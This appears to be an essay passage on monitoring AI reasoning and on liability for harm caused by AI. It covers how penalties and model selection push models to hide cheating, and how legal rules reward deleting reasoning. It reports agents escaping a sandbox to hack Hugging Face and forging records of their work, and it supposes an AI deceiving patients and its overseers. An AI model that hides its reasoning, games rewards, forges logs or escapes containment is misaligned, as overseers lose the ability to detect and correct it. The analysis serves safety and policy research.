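where I(Y;Z|X) is the information that the reasoning provides about cheating beyond what the prompt provides. If this is 0.02, even a perfect monitor gains at most 20 percentage points from reading. If it is zero, reading doesn't help at all.

A developer can't reward I(Y;Z|X) directly without knowing which attempts cheated. The bonus instead rewards the information that the reasoning gives about the whole output, which has two parts:

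I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The last term is information about everything in the output except whether it cheats. Reasoning that determined a program's variable names would increase this term and the bonus, but wouldn't help detect cheating. High mutual information is therefore necessary but not sufficient for useful monitoring.

The bonus can still reduce cheating if it is large enough. In the earlier example of a reasoning penalty, an honest attempt earned 0.20, an open cheat −0.05 and a hidden cheat 0.70. If informative reasoning earns an extra 0.60, an honest attempt earns 0.80 and an open cheat 0.55, while a hidden cheat still earns 0.70. Honesty then earns the most because an honest model can explain what it is about to do without setting off the monitor. With a bonus below 0.50, hidden cheating would still earn the most. In the coding experiment, the researchers scaled the bonus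 up and capped it at 0.5, though their other rewards differed from those in this example.

The researchers compared the bonus with an ideal alternative that used the correct labels, giving the model +1 when the monitor judged it correctly and −1 otherwise. On the coding and math tasks, the bonus led to nearly the same monitor accuracy without any labels. It also made the reasoning more complete. Adding it to the reasoning penalty raised average coverage from 1.7 to 2.6 out of 4 on the coding task and from 1.0 to 2.5 on the Lean task, while legibility stayed close to 4.

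The bonus may reduce accuracy. In a test on hard science questions, a model with about 120 billion parameters answered 81.6% correctly after training with the bonus and 91.4% after training on the task reward alone. But its accuracy with the bonus was at least 90% when the prompt described how the grader worked, so it is unclear whether the bonus caused the gap.

The theory has a limit that matters more to an overseer interested in intent. The proofs assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. That holds if Y is whether the code cheats, but not if Y is whether the model knew it was cheating. The bonus could keep reasoning informative about what a model will do but let it become less informative about why.

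### When reading turns into selection

Developers also choose which models to keep, and discarding those with alarming reasoning favors concealment even if no grader ever saw that reasoning.

Choosing the model with the cleanest reasoning usually creates much less pressure toward concealment than penalizing the reasoning directly. Suppose one candidate model in 10,000 would hide its cheating. A developer who trains ten candidates and keeps the one with the cleanest reasoning has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing such a model, because that is roughly the chance that any of the ten would hide its cheating. In general, choosing among *N* independently trained models can multiply the chance of getting a particular trait by at most *N*, and *N* is small when each model is expensive.

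The effect of a direct penalty compounds with every update. Suppose a model hides its cheating in one attempt out of 10,000, and each update raises the odds of hiding by 5%. After 200 updates, the odds are about 17,000 times higher, and the model hides its cheating in about 63% of attempts.

Selection is more dangerous if hiding is already common. If one candidate in ten hides its cheating, and such models always have the cleanest reasoning, choosing the cleanest of ten gives a 65% chance of picking a model that hides its cheating. Selection can also compound when each model builds on the last. A developer who picks the best of four versions, develops it further and repeats this ten times could in principle multiply the chance of a trait by 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, as long as the trait stays rare.

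The common responses to bad reasoning can be ranked roughly by how much they favor concealment:

| What the developer does after reading | Pressure toward concealment |
|---|---|
| Blocks a single action in use | None, if later training ignores the block |
| Repairs the task or the grader | Weak, because only cheats that nobody noticed still pay |
| Discards a finished model and trains another | Limited by the number of models tried |
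| Repeatedly builds on the version with the cleanest reasoning | Grows with each round |
| Removes attempts with bad reasoning from the examples a model imitates | Close to a direct penalty |
| Lowers the reward for flagged reasoning | Strong |

Filtering examples ranks so high because it works on individual attempts. Training a model to imitate only the attempts that pass a monitor is much like giving those attempts a reward of 1 and the others 0.

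Even repairs can leave behind the cheats that a model doesn't write about. Suppose a model has found ten cheats and writes openly about eight of them. Fixing those eight is progress, because it leaves the model with only two ways to cheat. But the model doesn't write about either of them, so reasoning that mentions no cheating is now much weaker evidence of honest work. To find the last two, the developer needs a check that doesn't rely on reasoning, such as inspecting a random sample of successful attempts by hand.

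A developer should discard a model whose reasoning is alarming enough, such as one that writes about escaping human control, even though doing so creates some selection pressure toward concealment. The developer's next step matters more for concealment. If it trains the same kind of model again until one has clean reasoning, it is selecting on reasoning. Finding and changing the task or data that produced the problem is closer to a repair. The developer could also record how many models and training methods it has rejected because of their reasoning, so that outside reviewers could roughly estimate how much selection had taken place.

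## Should a company's liability depend on what its AI was thinking?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The test environment was closed except for one link to the outside, and the models found a flaw in it. Two days later, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI on the repairs instead of suing. If it had sued, a court might have had to decide whether the agents' reasons mattered.

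The best rule for liability may differ from the best rule for training. Damages compensate a victim, who has lost the same amount whatever the agents intended. Companies also know the law in advance, so they can consult their lawyers and decide what their models will write down and how long to keep it, whereas training can reinforce concealment only after a model happens to conceal something.

### Whose intent does hacking law require?

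Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, assumes a human intended the break-in. No court has yet said how to measure intent when an AI system causes the break-in, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026).

A court could look at the AI's own intent. According to the legal news site Above the Law, OpenAI's models plainly meant to get into Hugging Face. The site cited *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), which argues that legal intent has never simply been a report on inner mental states, because courts routinely infer or impute it. But an AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be convicted based on its intent unless the law attributes that intent to the company. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* quotes the usual rule that corporate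 guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees."

A court could instead look at the person using the AI. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) describes a ruling that when an AI agent helps someone navigate a website, the user is the one who accesses the site. That makes sense when the user asked for the access, but OpenAI hadn't asked its agents to enter Hugging Face.

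Cohen and colleagues suggest relying on recklessness. One part of the Act covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage." They argue that running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off could qualify. However, recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Their main precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. Morris had written his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had put its agents in an environment meant to contain them.

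### Judging the people behind the AI

Ayres and Balkin would avoid these difficulties by judging the people who design, deploy and use AI programs. Their example is libel, where a public figure who sues must prove "actual malice," meaning the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot can't have that state of mind, someone it falsely accuses may have no claim. They would treat the chatbot as a defectively designed product and give everyone involved in making it a reason to reduce the risk, for example by filtering its output.

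Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court similarly held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries because they were an expression of the company's own business. The court rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves.

The main objection to judging companies by reasonable care is that it may demand too little. Under current law, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, developers pay only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliable, so a company could follow every established practice, cause serious harm and owe nothing. Ayres and Balkin can reply that strict liability, which they list as an option, is also an objective standard. Their argument is a good reason not to base liability on the AI's intent,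 but it doesn't settle how much the law should demand of the company.

### Giving the AI duties, or punishing it

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI*, would give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, where immunity rules often block lawsuits. O'Keefe (2025) argues in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that it makes little sense to say AIs should follow the law if, like cows, they have no legal duties.

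Many crimes require a mental state, which an AI may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is largely a disposition to pursue an end, which an agent can have without feeling anything. Courts already infer people's intent from outward evidence and could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, training and reasoning. A designer may not need to consider intent at all, because an agent that never makes a false statement to get someone's property can't commit fraud by false statement. But a court applying an ordinary fraud statute would still need to decide what the agent knew, unless legislators wrote separate offenses for AI.

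The article cites a 2025 Rhode Island bill that takes a mixed approach. Developers of certain models would be strictly liable for certain injuries to third parties, however careful the developers had been, if the model did something that would be negligent, tortious or criminal if an adult human did it. Since negligent conduct would be enough, victims would seldom have to prove what the AI intended.

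*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) considers whether to punish an AI itself when it does something criminal and no person is to blame. It begins with Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online market. Swiss police seized it in 2015 after it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Its makers had chosen the market, but a program designed to buy college dorm supplies might learn to make such purchases without anyone foreseeing it.

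Abbott and Sarch answer the objection that a machine has no guilty mind by pointing out that the law already convicts companies and that some offenses require no guilty mind. They still decide against punishing AI because it would require radical legal changes and might encourage claims for AI rights, while modest changes to criminal law and wider civil liability could provide most of the same benefits. Punishing AI would also not reach the people who make the decisions. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model without a trial, and the law needs to give the developer a reason to do so.

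### Making developers pay for all the harm

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes putting the development of the most advanced AI in the same category as keeping wild animals, so that developers would be strictly liable for the harm it causes. To cover disasters too large for any company to pay for, he would have courts impose extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse.

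Suppose an AI running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug then does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, or $10 million in all. A jury also finds that using this AI carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive another $20 million.

Critics worry that strict liability would hold back useful AI. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. But a developer that pays for all the harm and earns only part of the benefit may abandon a worthwhile project too. His better answer is that governments can subsidize the benefits directly. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), he still argued that the law did too little.

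The extra damages could make the AI's state of mind relevant again. To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a jury would want to know why the AI recruited patients improperly. An honest misreading of the rules would suggest a small risk, and deliberate deception a much larger one. That finding could add $2 billion in damages, compared with $10 million for the injuries. A company that was strictly liable for the injuries would therefore still have a lot to gain if nobody could read its AI's reasoning.

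Slabe proposes a new crime, a company's failure to prevent serious harm by its AI. Prosecutors would have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's system, but not the AI's intent. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions, as under a 2023 British fraud law. Slabe opposes strict liability for this crime because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the message of a conviction. His proposal gives companies a good reason to document their precautions, but not necessarily to keep what their AI agents wrote.

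At the end of September 2026, U.S. senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) created this rule, the state's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

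The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted." It doesn't create strict liability, so an injured person still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for the claim. The defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, a developer couldn't defend itself by saying that its agents chose the target themselves, but it could make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen their escape.

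The agents' reasoning could then be evidence of what the company knew. If earlier transcripts showed agents looking for ways out of their test environment, the company could hardly call the escape unforeseeable. Not having read the transcripts might be a poor excuse, because negligence also covers risks that a reasonably careful developer would have discovered.

### A chain of thought in court

VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in *Behind the Curtain* that AI companies face many court fights with "a historic paper trail to tap." O'Keefe and colleagues compare a chain of thought to a person's written explanation of what he was doing and why. If an agent wrote that its action would have a certain result, that is good evidence that it "knew" this, and may help prove intent. They are more cautious about inferring that an agent was innocent because its reasoning contains no guilty thoughts. That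 caution makes sense, since a model can easily leave a plan out of its reasoning.

American evidence law seems to put few obstacles in the way of admitting an AI's chain of thought. The hearsay rule keeps many out-of-court statements from a jury, but it applies only to statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court approved the use of a Google Earth image with an automatically placed marker because the program, not a person, had made the assertion. A chain of thought might be admitted for the same reason if the judge found it authentic and reliable.

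A company would also struggle to withhold an agent's written reasoning. Attorney-client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared for litigation. Neither normally covers what an agent writes while doing its job. Corporations have no right against self-incrimination either, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1906.

Establishing that the transcripts are authentic may be the harder problem. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites METR's finding that the agents had looked for ways to forge, change or erase the record of their work, which they expected a scorer to check. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful forgeries, all of them small, and METR couldn't rule out that it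 had missed better ones. The investigators also had no access to the main model, so they couldn't rerun its decisions with different evidence, as Anthropic did after its own incidents.

Genuine reasoning can mislead a court too. A defendant could read a jury the passages in which Claude Mythos 5 called the internet a simulation. Anthropic's reruns suggested that this belief explained little of what the model did, but a plaintiff usually couldn't run such tests.

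*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems that people can't monitor undermine accountability, and that making AI more capable must not make it harder to scrutinize. It begins with that year's break-ins by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Hugging Face investigation supports this argument, since the investigators would have had much less evidence if the agents had written nothing down. But how much accountability is lost depends on the legal rule. If a victim only has to prove that a company's agents broke in and did damage, a record of the agents' actions may be enough.

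### How a liability rule can reward silence

An example shows how the liability rule affects what a company wants its models to write. Suppose each incident does $10 million of harm. A company that reads its agents' reasoning catches some problems early and has four incidents a year, while a company using a model whose reasoning nobody can read has ten. If victims must prove the AI's intent, they win 60% of cases when they have the reasoning and 15% when they don't. In the last row, the company is strictly liable, but victims trace 80% of incidents to it when it keeps records and 25% when it doesn't.

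| What the company pays per year | Reads the reasoning and keeps it | Reads the reasoning and deletes it | Uses an unreadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove the AI's intent | $24 million | $6 million | $15 million |
| Strict liability, every incident traced | $40 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| Strict liability, tracing depends on records | $32 million | $10 million | $25 million |

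If liability depends on intent, a company that keeps its agents' reasoning can save $9 million a year by switching to the unreadable model, even though the harm to others rises from $40 million to $100 million. Under strict liability with perfect tracing, the same switch costs the company $60 million. This is a strong argument for strict liability, which gives companies a reason to value readable reasoning as a warning.

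In the last row, victims can't tell who harmed them. As in Shavell's model, strict liability deters less when harms go unnoticed, and here the company can make them harder to trace. This concern is realistic, since Cohen and colleagues report that two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first disclosure hadn't detected the intrusions themselves.

Strict liability also gives a company no reason to keep the reasoning after reading it. In the second row, keeping and deleting cost the same, but stored text could lead to other claims. It might show that nobody responded when a monitor flagged the agents, which could support punitive damages, or that the company had misled customers about its safeguards. If such claims added $5 million per incident, keeping the text would cost $20 million a year more than deleting it. The company would still prefer a model whose reasoning it can read, but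 it would want to delete the text quickly.

Some companies may keep records of their AI's reasoning anyway, because they can learn from them. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old transcripts. Companies also have a legal reason to keep some records. Cohen and colleagues advise them to document every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness. Employees can write such an analysis with a court in mind, but a company that wanted its agents' reasoning to read equally well in court might have to train them to write that way, which would mean grading the reasoning.

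### Missing records

Legislators could require companies to keep records. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain safety incidents. But LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that these laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep. A federal bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require covered agents to maintain records of their actions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Under strict liability, such records would help victims trace the harm. They would be less useful for deciding whether the company could have foreseen the harm, or how close an accident came to catastrophe.

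Courts can also draw an adverse inference, assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes this difficult for electronic records in American federal courts. It applies only to information that a party should have kept because it expected or was already involved in a lawsuit. Even then, a judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavorable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A company that routinely deleted all reasoning after a day, under a policy adopted before any incident, might well avoid the inference. The rule doesn't apply at all to reasoning that a model never wrote down.

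The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, is tougher. It treats software, including AI, as a product. If a company doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. If a product's technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect was likely. But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so it wouldn't help a company like Hugging Face.

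A strong presumption could reverse the incentives in the first row of the table. Suppose courts presumed bad intent whenever the reasoning was missing, so that victims who lacked it as evidence won 90% of the time. Deleting the reasoning would then cost the company $36 million a year and using an unreadable model $90 million, compared with $24 million for keeping the reasoning. But the presumption wouldn't address misleading reasoning. Keeping reasoning that always looked innocent would be the cheapest option, so a company would have a reason to train its models to produce it. Strict liability avoids that problem as long as damages don't depend on what the AI was thinking.

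Aviation law suggests a way to preserve records while making them less risky to keep. Airliners must carry cockpit voice recorders, but federal law restricts what the parties to a lawsuit can obtain from them. A judge can allow more if a fair trial requires it. A similar law could require AI developers to store their systems' reasoning for a fixed period and give accident investigators full access. Courts could use the reasoning to establish who caused the harm, but not to increase the damages because of what the AI intended. This protection shouldn't extend to the company's own conduct. If employees read a warning in the reasoning and ignored it, the victim should be able to prove that.
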